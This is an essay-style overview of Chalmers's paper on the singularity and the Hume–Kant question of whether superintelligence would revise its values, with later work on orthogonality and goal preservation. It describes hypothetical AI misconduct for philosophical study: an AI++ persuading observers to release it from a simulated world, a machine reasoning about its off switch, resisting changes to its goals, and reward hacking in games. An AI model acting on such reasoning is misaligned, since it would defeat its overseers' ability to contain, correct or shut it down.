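# Chalmers's "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010) on Humean and Kantian superintelligence

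## Chalmers's paper and the question of what a superintelligence would value

*The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) is a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers about what would happen if machines became more intelligent than people. Most of its 59 pages in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* deal with whether such machines will come, how people might keep them safe, and whether a person could survive a move from brain to computer. Fewer than two pages deal with whether a machine's values depend on its intelligence. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that reason does not determine what anyone should want. His German contemporary Immanuel Kant thought that some values are more rational than others. If Hume was right, a machine far more intelligent than any person could want anything, and its makers would have to get its values right themselves. If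 Kant was right, the machine might revise the values its makers gave it, perhaps for the better.

### Good's argument and the 2009 talk

The paper's main argument dates back to a 1965 article by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Chalmers quotes the passage up to that point, but Good's sentence continues with the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it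 under control. Whether people could count on the machine to be that docile depends on what it values.

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" later, in 1983, and people have since used it for anything from rapid technological change to a literal point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers uses it in a middle sense, to mean an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one.

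Chalmers is best known for his work on consciousness, but in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his answer to 26 commentaries on the paper, he recalls first thinking about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. An invitation to the Singularity Summit spurred him to develop the idea. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence held the conference in New York on 3 and 4 October 2009. KurzweilAI, in *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), billed him as director of the Centre for Consciousness at the Australian National University. Khan (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, gives the title of his talk as "Simulation and the Singularity" and reports that Chalmers admitted to being an outsider.

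Wood (2009), another member of the audience, wrote a fuller account in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*. According to Wood, the talk already had the three grades of machine intelligence that organise the paper, and much of it was about how to create AI safely inside a simulated world. Wood mentions neither Hume nor Kant, but he says he left a lot out, so the talk may still have included the comparison.

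Chalmers wanted the paper to draw academic philosophers and scientists into the discussion of an intelligence explosion. Good's article had drawn little notice in universities, and later discussion had taken place mostly in internet forums, popular books and the Singularity Institute's workshops. Chalmers suspected that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off, and he thought this a shame. An intelligence explosion could end disease and poverty, or end the human race, so even a small chance of one deserves some thought. The practical questions also raise philosophical ones. Judging whether an explosion would be good or bad requires some view of how intelligence relates to value. Chalmers concedes in a footnote that others had discussed his main themes many times before. He meant to add rigour by numbering his premises, so that a sceptic would have to say which of them fails. Awret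 (2012), in his *Introduction* to the journal's symposium on the paper, credits Chalmers with the first detailed and comprehensive philosophical analysis of the idea.

### From AI to AI++

Chalmers defines three grades of machine. AI is artificial intelligence of human level or greater, meaning at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

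1. Absent defeaters, AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be superintelligence before too long. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, and he regards these estimates as conservative.

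Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too. For the second premise, he expects that people will soon improve whatever method first produces AI and get something more intelligent. Brain emulation is hard to improve in this way, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not more intelligent. Chalmers replies that emulated brains would probably help people find a method that can be improved to produce greater intelligence.

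The third premise is Good's reasoning in stricter form. AI₁ is the first AI+, and δ is the margin by which its intelligence exceeds its creator's. If every machine in the series, AIₙ, can create a successor, AIₙ₊₁, that exceeds it by at least δ, then the series continues by induction, and enough steps of size δ will reach AI++. To make sure that the steps add up to superintelligence, Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio. For example, if each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker and superintelligence takes a hundredfold increase, 49 generations are enough. The crucial assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

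Some people doubt that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured across humans and machines, so Chalmers restates the argument without it. The new version needs a self-amplifying capacity G, such as programming skill, where systems with more of it can create systems with still more. It also needs a capacity H that people care about and that G "loosely tracks", meaning that for any level of H, there is some level of G above which every system exceeds that level of H. If G explodes, so does H. Whether G tracks H is a substantive question for each H. Chalmers finds it more plausible that G tracks the capacity to do science than the capacity to be happy, and he suggests that intelligence might correlate well with calculation and less well with wisdom. The passage on Hume and Kant in effect raises the same question about moral goodness.

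"Absent defeaters" means that nothing stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create further intelligent systems. A nuclear war could be a defeater, and so could a decision to build no successors. Chalmers deliberately defines defeaters narrowly, because if they included everything that might prevent superintelligence, the conclusion would be close to trivial. An error in the proportionality thesis, for example, would make a premise false but would not count as a defeater. He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, arising from what people or machines want. Values could therefore affect whether the explosion happens at all, since an AI+ that did not want successors might end the series.

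Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the probability of its arriving before 2100 at over one half. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in late 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, while human researchers still set the agenda. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still described superintelligence as a future development.

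Throughout the argument, Chalmers defines intelligence entirely by the physical outputs a system produces or is disposed to produce. This definition lets him avoid a dispute with the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, who had argued that an emulation of a human brain need not have a mind or be intelligent. Chalmers thinks they are mistaken, but a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

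### Values, and two ways to constrain a machine

Chalmers uses "values" as a neutral term for a system's goals, desires and preferences. One of his examples is a "singularity bomb", an AI+ whose first value is the destruction of the planet and whose second is the creation of ever more intelligent machines that share its aims. He admits that describing AI+ or AI++ in terms of values may be a sort of anthropomorphism, since such systems might be too foreign for the description to be useful. His working assumption is that they do have values, and that they think, reason and make decisions.

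Values matter so much to Chalmers because machines may pass them on. If people value scientific progress, they can build AI and AI+ that value it too. Those machines will naturally create successors that value it, and so on up to AI++. A mistake in the original values would be passed on in the same way. Once AI++ exists, what happens in the world may depend largely on what it values.

Chalmers divides safety measures into two classes. One class, external constraints, concerns the relations between a machine and people. His main example is to create AI inside a leakproof virtual world, so that people can study it before giving it access to the real world. He concludes that this would help with early systems but not with the most advanced ones, because people have to observe the machine to learn anything from it, and an AI++ that wanted to get out could work out how to persuade its observers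 to release it. He judges confining an AI++ "almost certainly impossible".

Internal constraints concern the machine's own structure. Designers might limit its capacities, for instance by building a system that answers questions but has no goals. Chalmers sees this as a possible first step but expects it to be unstable in the long run, because someone will eventually build autonomous machines, if only by emulating brains. Designers might also constrain the machine's values. If confinement cannot hold a superintelligence that wants to leave, safety depends largely on its not wanting to do harm, so most of section 6 of the paper is about values.

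How hard it is to give a superintelligence human values depends on where it comes from. Chalmers calls a system human-based if it is an enhanced human being or an emulation of one. Such a system would probably have the same basic values as its human source, though some of its other values might shift with its circumstances. Emulations, for example, might value emulations more highly than other people do, because they share a concern for self-preservation. A human-based system would probably inherit human faults as well, but people at least understand those. A machine built some other way need not share any human values unless someone manages to instill them.

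Chalmers therefore prefers the human-based route, at least from the standpoint of human self-interest, and "Human-based AI first (if possible)" is the first of the maxims that sum up his advice. But in the 2009 talk, according to Wood, he described brain emulation as "not extendible" and said he thought simulated evolution was the most likely route. In the paper, he accepts that other research programmes may well reach AI+ first and thinks it unrealistic to try to deter them.

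### Good for people, and good from a neutral standpoint

Advice about which machines to build requires a standard for a good outcome, and Chalmers distinguishes two. Agent-relative (or subjective) value is how good a future would be for oneself and those one cares about. Agent-neutral (or objective) value, which includes moral value, is how good it is, from a relatively neutral standpoint, that such a future comes about.

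The two standards often agree. By both, ending disease would be good and destroying all sentient life would be bad. They differ in a case that Chalmers mentions only briefly, the wholesale replacement of human beings by nonhuman systems. This would plausibly be bad for the people replaced and for anyone who cares about them, but one can argue that it would be good from a neutral standpoint, at least on the view that the objective value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. Chalmers does not endorse that view or try to settle the matter.

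The same split applies to Chalmers's preference for human-based AI. Self-interest clearly favours it, but he is less sure that morality does. Given a choice between enhancing human beings and creating "an objectively better species", he can see the moral calculation going either way. When he predicts disaster if a powerful machine has the wrong values, he adds that he means disaster relative to human values. A machine could therefore have excellent values by the neutral standard and still be very bad for people.

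### The passage on Hume and Kant

Chalmers compares Hume and Kant at the end of section 6, on pages 36 and 37 of the journal, just after discussing how to give machines good values. He says he has so far largely assumed Hume's view that a system can have any values, however intelligent and rational it is. If Kant was right that some values are more rational than others, and if intelligence goes along with rationality, a sufficiently intelligent machine might reject the values it started with. That would make its values harder to control but might also make them better, even to the point of a "morality explosion". Chalmers names several places where this reasoning could fail. He writes that he sympathizes more with Hume than with Kant, though he cannot be certain.

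## The Humean view: intelligence leaves values open

Chalmers leans towards the Humean view, but he states it in one sentence and gives no argument for it. Hume did argue for something close to it, though he was writing about people and what he called reason.

### Hume's argument

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act without a passion, his word for any desire, aversion or emotion. He describes reason as tracing abstract relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and discovering causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt or go to market, and without such a desire the arithmetic would not move him to act. Likewise, knowing that one thing causes another cannot affect what people do if they are indifferent to both.

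Hume infers that reason cannot hold a passion back either, because only a contrary impulse could do that and reason cannot produce one. This is why he says that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He also argues that a passion cannot contradict the truth as a false belief does, because it does not represent anything. In this respect, being angry is like being thirsty or more than five feet tall.

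Hume allows a passion to be called unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when someone acting on it chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then, he considers the judgment unreasonable, not the passion. He holds that without such a mistake, no preference is contrary to reason, including preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, or choosing one's own ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness.

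Learning still changes much of what people want. Someone who longs for a fruit stops wanting it after learning that it tastes bad. On Hume's account, a superintelligent machine might revise many of its subordinate aims as it learned more, while keeping the aims it valued for their own sake. Hume also argues that reason often seems to motivate people because some passions, such as benevolence and the love of life, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. If he is right, people who reason their way to kindness had some kindness to begin with, whereas a machine might start with none.

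### Three claims that go by Hume's name

Writers use "Humean" for at least three claims:

1. Beliefs alone cannot motivate action. Some desire is necessary too.
2. No final end, meaning something wanted for its own sake, is irrational.
3. Any level of intelligence can coexist with any values.

Hume argues for the first two claims, but the third does not follow from them. Suppose that every workable method of building a very intelligent machine made it fond of people. Beliefs would still need desires to motivate action, and no end would be irrational, but the third claim would be false. The third claim could also be true without the other two. If intelligence is only skill at getting what one wants, a machine could be highly intelligent while pursuing an irrational end.

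Chalmers's wording covers both the second and third claims, since he allows arbitrary values at any degree of rationality as well as intelligence. His advice on design depends only on the weaker claim that a machine's growing intelligence will not, by itself, correct its values. That advice holds even if some ends are irrational, provided a machine can go on pursuing them.

Even the third claim doesn't quite support the advice, because it is only about what could exist. Superintelligent machines with terrible values might be possible but hardly ever arise. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that writers on AI risk defend the bare possibility and then rely on a much stronger claim about likelihood. This objection applies less to Chalmers than to some, since he predicts disaster only if a powerful machine has the wrong values.

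### Can designers keep goals apart from reasoning?

In footnote 20, Chalmers describes a Humean architecture as one in which goals and desires are independent of both theoretical reason, which works out what is true, and instrumental reason, which works out how to achieve things. A simple chess program is a fair example. One part scores the final positions and another searches for moves that lead to high scores. If a programmer reversed the scores, the program would search for losing moves just as effectively.

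Chalmers observes that people who discuss values in AI tend to assume an architecture of this kind. He grants that such an architecture is possible, "at least in limited systems", but he does not find it obvious that all AIs will have one, that humans have one, or that it is an effective route to AI.

These doubts are more pressing now than in 2010 because language models learn facts and values from the same human text. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence and values are not separate in such models, because the values they absorb help them focus on what is relevant. An intelligence without such values would face the frame problem, the difficulty of telling which of countless facts matter in a given situation. He argues that the possibilities multiply too fast for any physical computer to evaluate them all. If he is right, a pure reasoner with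 a goal added separately would never become superintelligent in the real world.

At most, this shows that a capable system needs some understanding of what matters to people, which it could have without acting on it. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), accept that today's more capable models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. Capable models that lack this training, or have been fine-tuned to remove it, do not show the same alignment. This counts against Heylighen, because a model's conduct can change while its knowledge stays much the same.

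Myers and Everett's nine studies, with 3,895 participants, examined what people believe. In two of the pilot studies, participants rated an AI, read about a breakthrough that raised its intelligence, and then rated it as more moral than before. Many people seem to expect good values to come with intelligence.

### Ways to give a machine its values

If intelligence does not supply good values, the machine's makers must, starting with the first systems in the series. For machines not based on human beings, Chalmers suggests instilling respect for human survival, well-being and commands, and then much else that people care about, such as science, peace and justice. A machine could value the fulfilment of human values, whatever they are, but then an AI++ might fulfil them by changing them. Or it could directly value the same things people do, but it might then compete with people for them.

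The most direct method is to write a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. A machine that follows decision theory picks the action with the highest expected number, so whoever writes the function controls the machine's values. But nobody knows how to write down what people want. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, drew on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and difficult to specify. Heylighen finds the same difficulty in shopping. A buyer cares about price, safety, beauty, sustainability and endless other things, but could not say whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or one and a half times. People are also unaware of many of the values they rely on.

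Chalmers points out that designers have less control over machines that learn or evolve. They can choose the starting state and the algorithm, and reward or select for certain behaviour. This produces a system disposed to behave that way, but the values behind the behaviour may not be the ones they intended. Dung gives an example in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024): AI systems that exploit flaws in video games by moving in circles indefinitely to collect rewards instead of playing as they should.

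Chalmers worries most about AI produced by evolution, because systems that evolved by maximizing their own reproduction are not especially likely to defer to another species. This is awkward for him if simulated evolution is the most likely route to AI, as he reportedly said in 2009.

A machine's values could be disastrous for people without being hostile to them. Chalmers imagines a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, and he concludes that people could not expect to survive in the long run. He does not say why, but the reason is presumably that people take up land and energy the machine could use for research. He thinks their chances would be unclear at best even if the machine valued them as one kind of conscious or intelligent life among others.

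The economist Robin Hanson had argued that whether machines obey the law matters more than whether they share human values. Chalmers replies that a machine with different values and much more power than humans would have little incentive to obey human laws. Its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

### Keeping the values through many generations

Even if the first machines have good values, Chalmers sees several ways for a long series of successors to lose them. In a crisis, a machine might have to build a powerful successor at once to save the world, with no time to get the successor's values right. A very careful machine could also make a change with consequences it did not foresee.

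The risk of losing the original values compounds over generations, as a simple calculation (not from Chalmers) illustrates. If each generation independently keeps its predecessor's values with probability p, the values survive n generations with probability pⁿ. This probability is about 0.61 for 50 generations at p = 0.99, and about 0.36 for 20 generations at p = 0.95. A 90 per cent chance of surviving 50 generations requires p to be about 0.998.

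The formula pⁿ assumes that each step's success is independent of the others. If instead all the machines copy their values by the same method, which is either sound or unsound, then one success makes the next more likely and the long-run odds are better than pⁿ. Later machines may also be better at copying values. If the first step fails with probability 0.05 and each later step is half as likely to fail as the one before, the values survive with probability about 0.90 however long the series runs. On the other hand, later machines may face design problems that earlier ones didn't, which would lower p. The formula also treats values as either kept or lost, when they might drift a little at each step.

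The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to remove the risk by designing AI systems and proving that they, and every system they created, would always have certain benign values. (Jürgen Schmidhuber, a commentator in the 2012 symposium, had designed a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile by its existing goals.) Chalmers considers provable benignity an ideal to aim for but thinks it optimistic to expect the first AI++ to be built that way. A proof would also cover only values that someone had stated formally, so the problem with utility functions applies here too. Without a proof, Chalmers would make as sure as possible that the first generation of AI+ had benign values, and let those machines work out how best to pass them on.

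His other suggestion is to go slowly. Designers could give the first AI and AI+ systems a strong aversion to creating further systems, study them carefully, and only then decide whether to build the next generation, which would have the same aversion. Chalmers calls this "very far from foolproof". Designers would have to instil the aversion with the same imperfect methods they use for any other value, and a rival could leave it out. When he discussed a government ban on AI research with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus was that the United States would not try one, because a foreign power would then be more likely to develop advanced AI first. A developer might refuse to go slowly for the same reason.

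### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the third Humean claim the orthogonality thesis and stated it more carefully. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) proposes that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. On this view, a superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very dim system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

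Hume's theory of motivation would help Bostrom answer the objection that enough intelligence brings certain beliefs, which in turn bring certain motives. But Bostrom holds that his orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation those beliefs produced. It might be extremely intelligent and never acquire the beliefs. Or someone might build an optimizing system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires.

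The thesis also does not require every end to be rational. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way unless they fall on a Tuesday. He would choose great suffering on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Bostrom leaves open whether this is irrational, because the man could be a superb planner either way. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even if every fully rational agent would grasp the moral facts and act on them, a machine could have flawless instrumental rationality and lack whatever else full rationality requires.

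Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is therefore weaker than the Humean view as Chalmers defines it, because a machine that is intelligent but irrational could satisfy the thesis. Bostrom adds that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible without being easy to build. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a similarly modest version of the thesis, on which training a very capable AI does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, including human welfare.

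Which goals a superintelligence is likely to have is a separate question. A post on Oxford University Press's blog (2015) defends "Humeanism about superintelligence" on the grounds that a superintelligence could have many different origins. Programs for fighting wars, proving theorems and comforting lonely people would be unlikely to all end up with the same goals.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum post from April 2026, argues that competition would narrow the range of goals. Among agents that persist, improve themselves and compete, it argues, those whose goals favour greater intelligence have a Darwinian advantage, so if the process settled on any final goal, it would be the pursuit of intelligence itself. This is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which concerns what could be built, not what would prevail under competition. The argument bears more directly on Chalmers,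 whose AI++ comes at the end of a long series of AI systems. It offers people little comfort, because a machine devoted to intelligence may be as indifferent to them as one devoted to science.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis on its own terms but deny that it can support the usual case for AI risk. They reconstruct that case from two premises: (1) superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and (2) any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think each premise is true on a charitable reading, but the first concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and the second concerns instrumental intelligence. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion that AI threatens human existence does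 not follow.

Müller and Cannon argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout does not help. A general intelligence could reflect on its goals, as people do. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that there are better things to do. A purely instrumental intelligence may lack this ability, but then it is hard to see how it becomes dangerous. A Go program considers only moves on a board. To threaten anyone, it would have to consider things beyond the game and realise, for instance, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. They ask why a machine that can realise this could not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

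They read Chalmers's footnote as granting that a purely instrumental superintelligence is possible. This goes further than Chalmers did, since he was sure of Humean designs only in limited systems. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) count the paper among the few scholarly works by sceptics, who have mostly made their case in the media.

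The best reply is that a machine could be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and asks how it would decide whether preserving ecosystems is a better goal. It needs a standard for comparing the two, and since it has not yet changed its goal, that standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard it should nearly always keep its goal, though an exception would be if a stronger machine offered it a huge number of paperclips to switch. Dung makes the related point that skill in moral reasoning is different from moral motivation, so a superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers without caring about their conclusions.

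This reply answers the charge of ambiguity. Noticing the off switch helps a machine win at Go, so instrumental intelligence is enough to explain why it would think about the switch and act on that thought. The machine can also think that some things are more important than Go, but its goal gives it no reason to act on that. The reply assumes that the machine has a fixed final goal, which Häggström admits makes his argument somewhat circular. The assumption would be false if there were an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent would both discover and obey.

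He also reports an intermediate possibility suggested to him by Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk. A machine that revises its goals might settle on one of a limited number of stable sets of goals. Designers would then have less freedom than on the Humean view, and would need to give the machine initial goals that lead it to a good set.

People seem to change their final goals, and Dung has two answers. Their real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises, or people and machines may differ. For machines he has some evidence from reinforcement learning, where developers can train a system to become excellent at maximizing almost any reward they specify, including a trivial one such as a game score. He leaves open whether every such reward could produce the wide range of real-world abilities a superintelligence would need.

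Häggström and Dung share the premise that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that this is false. An agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to its ends, because the goal is no longer one of its ends. Keeping a goal may well be useful for achieving it, but dropping it breaks no rule of instrumental rationality. One might object that the agent still has the goal when it chooses to drop it, and can foresee that this will make the goal less likely to be achieved.

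Even if the three authors are right, their argument does not save Müller and Cannon's objection, since a machine that is free to give up paperclips still needs some reason to take up morality. Their argument does more to weaken the hope that later generations would keep their values more reliably than earlier ones. An extremely intelligent machine could give up the values its makers gave it without making any error of instrumental reasoning.

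## The Kantian view: from greater intelligence to greater morality

Chalmers attributes two claims to Kant without naming either. The weak Kantian thesis is that some values are more rational than others. The strong Kantian thesis is that a fully rational system is fully moral. The weak thesis doesn't specify which values are more rational. It would be true, for example, if the only irrational preferences were oddities like the indifference to future Tuesdays that Parfit imagined. A consistent egoist could then be as rational as a saint. If egoism is immoral, the strong thesis implies that no egoist is fully rational.

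### Kant's argument

One of Kant's examples in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) shows why he ties morality to reason. A man needs a loan and knows he can't repay it, but nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay it. Kant thinks the man should ask what would happen if everyone in need made such promises. Nobody would believe them, so nobody would lend. His policy works only as long as most people don't follow it, so he is making an exception for himself. Kant counts this as a failure of reason, because whatever justifies an action for one person must justify it for anyone in the same position.

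A follower of Hume can reply that the man has made no mistake. He wants the money, he has no wish for everyone else to lie, and his lie will probably work. Kant needs the further premise that a rational agent acts only on policies it could will everyone to follow. Much of the dispute is over whether that premise is a requirement of reason or already a moral one.

Kant meant his principle to bind all rational beings, which would include a rational machine. He thought a perfectly rational will would follow it without struggle, whereas humans have inclinations that conflict with it and so experience morality as a command.

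### Does intelligence bring rationality?

Chalmers gets from intelligence to safety in a few sentences. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. More intelligence brings more rationality.
2. Rationality constrains values.
3. A fully rational system is fully moral.
4. A supermoral system is benign towards human beings.

If all four steps hold, an intelligence explosion brings a "morality explosion", and the makers of the first machines could give them the wrong values without causing disaster. Chalmers raises doubts about the first three steps and adds that one might simply reject Kant's claims. About the last step, he writes only that people could "presumably" expect supermoral machines to be benign.

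Chalmers doubts the first step because a system can be intelligent without being rational. This is easy to imagine on his definition of intelligence, which covers only a system's outputs. The 2015 Oxford University Press blog post *What might superintelligences value?* grants that Humeanism about superintelligence seems reasonable but warns against simply assuming it. Its example is a "myopic machine" that is extremely efficient at getting what it wants but has no rational sophistication. The post argues that even if rational agents converge on the same values, this machine would not be one of those agents. An intelligence explosion would increase whatever abilities help machines to design better machines, which may not include the ability to judge whether a goal is worth having.

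The evidence from humans is suggestive at most. In a summary of his own paper, Dung grants that more intelligent people should be better at moral reasoning, other things being equal, and cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. But Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, were committed Nazis. The effect of scientists' intelligence is also hard to separate from the effects of their education and of having foreign and Jewish colleagues.

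Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's more specific reason to expect intelligence and morality to go together. Drawing partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, Railton suggests that people learn to respond to moral considerations and to ordinary evidence through processes that depend on each other. If machines were similar, removing their moral sensitivity might seriously damage their general intelligence. Railton claims only that moral ability may come by default, not that every superintelligence would have to be moral. Dung's distinction between moral skill and moral motivation applies here too, since Railton's hypothesis could be true of a machine's moral understanding without being true of its motivation.

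### What the weak thesis implies for control

There is a reasonable case that rationality constrains values to some extent. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, who develops a character of Parfit's and names her Hortense. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plan how to stop herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that her practical reasoning is incoherent. If he is right, a machine with preferences like hers would have a reason to change them.

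Street set out to defend indifference to future Tuesdays. She also describes someone with a strange evolutionary history who stops minding pain every Tuesday, and who can therefore plan for Tuesdays without conflict. So incoherence seems to lie in how preferences fit together rather than in any one of them, a point a Humean could accept.

Chalmers thinks that, on the Kantian view, later machines might be harder to control but might also have better values. The weak thesis is enough to make them harder to control, provided that intelligence correlates with rationality. Suppose that designers make a machine care more about human beings than about equally intelligent machines. After some reflection, it decides that the difference between flesh and silicon is as arbitrary as the difference between Tuesday and Wednesday, and it stops favouring people. If the weak thesis is true, this change could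 make the machine more rational. The thesis does not guarantee that the change makes the machine more moral, and it could be very bad for people. Chalmers himself notes that even if intelligence and values are not independent, it does not follow that intelligence correlates with morality.

Malicious designers would lose control too. A "singularity bomb" built to destroy the planet might come to see that goal as pointless. But the weak thesis does not guarantee this either, because it leaves open whether destroying the planet is irrational.

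### Is a fully rational system fully moral?

Chalmers suspects that Kant may have in mind a distinctive kind of rationality, one "infused already with morality". If so, the argument from greater intelligence to greater morality uses "rationality" in two senses. Greater intelligence plausibly brings greater rationality in the sense of good planning, but good planners can be wicked. If rationality includes morality, a fully rational system is moral, but there is less reason to expect greater intelligence to make a system more rational in that sense.

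Chalmers writes that for Kant rationality correlates with morality, and he explains this as the claim that a fully rational system will be fully moral. That claim does not imply that a more rational system will be more moral. Let m(r) be how well a system behaves when its rationality is r, with both measured from 0 to 1. The strong thesis implies only that m(1) = 1. A morality explosion requires m to rise with r, at least between human beings and AI++, and m might fall over part of that range. For example, a tyrant who learns to plan ahead has become more rational and will probably do more harm. AI++ could also be superintelligent and still be far from r = 1.

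Hooker and Kim (2019) apply Kant's reasoning directly to machines in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*. They define an autonomous action as behaviour that can be explained both by physical causes and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite can be explained only by physical causes. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent, and Hooker and Kim hold that ethical principles are simply conditions for coherence.

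Their main principle is that an agent must be able to rationally believe that its reasons would still make sense if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Lying because deception is convenient fails this test for the same reason the false promise does. Lying to the Nazi police about where Anne Frank was hiding passes, because the purpose was to avoid revealing her location, and that would work even if everyone with that purpose lied and the police believed nobody.

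An agent also has to state its real reason in full. An ambulance's designer might write a separate rule for using the siren on each non-emergency route at each hour, so that no single rule would lead other drivers to ignore sirens. But the real reason behind every rule is to save time, and if all ambulances used their sirens to save time, drivers would ignore the sirens. Hooker and Kim derive respect for others' autonomy in a similar way. Anyone who overrides another agent's plans for some reason must accept that others could override their own plans for the same reason, which Hooker and Kim regard as a contradiction.

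Hooker and Kim conclude that unethical behaviour is not autonomous action. This conclusion depends on building morality into the definition of autonomy, which is close to what Chalmers warned about. On their account, a machine that lies for convenience is merely behaving, not acting autonomously, but the people it deceives are no better off. Hooker and Kim accept that a machine outside human control could ignore any code of ethics its makers programmed into it. They advise building machines that are autonomous in the full sense, which they call "an extremely daunting challenge", perhaps achievable only in limited domains such as driving. This proposal for designers gives little reason to expect machines to become more moral as they become more intelligent.

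It also may not be true that coherence rules out very bad goals. A machine that wants only paperclips could agree that any agent, itself included, should be dismantled whenever this would produce more paperclips. It could therefore endorse interference with itself without contradicting any of its plans. Petersen cites a similar objection that the philosopher Allan Gibbard made to Christine Korsgaard, a leading modern defender of Kant's approach. Gibbard argued that a Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible seems perfectly coherent.

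Another argument, which Dung attributes to Häggström, connects intelligence with morality through moral knowledge. If there are objective moral truths and people can know them, a superintelligence would know them too. If strong moral internalism is also true, anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right must have some motivation to do it, so the superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Many specialists hold or lean towards these views. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism.

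Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. Strong internalists allow that someone could discuss ethics brilliantly and feel no pull to act on any of it, but they deny that such a person sincerely makes moral judgments. So if a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that the machine had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Dung writes that this "is not comforting". Many internalists hold a weaker view anyway, on which moral judgments motivate only people who are, say, psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

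### Petersen's argument from learning goals

Petersen tries to show that superintelligence would tend to be ethical, but he does not rely on Kant's claim that coherent agents must be ethical. He begins by arguing that goals are hard to specify. An instruction to maximize paperclips leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that will never hold paper because the machine has used up all the paper. Designers cannot program every answer in advance, so the machine has to learn what its final goal is.

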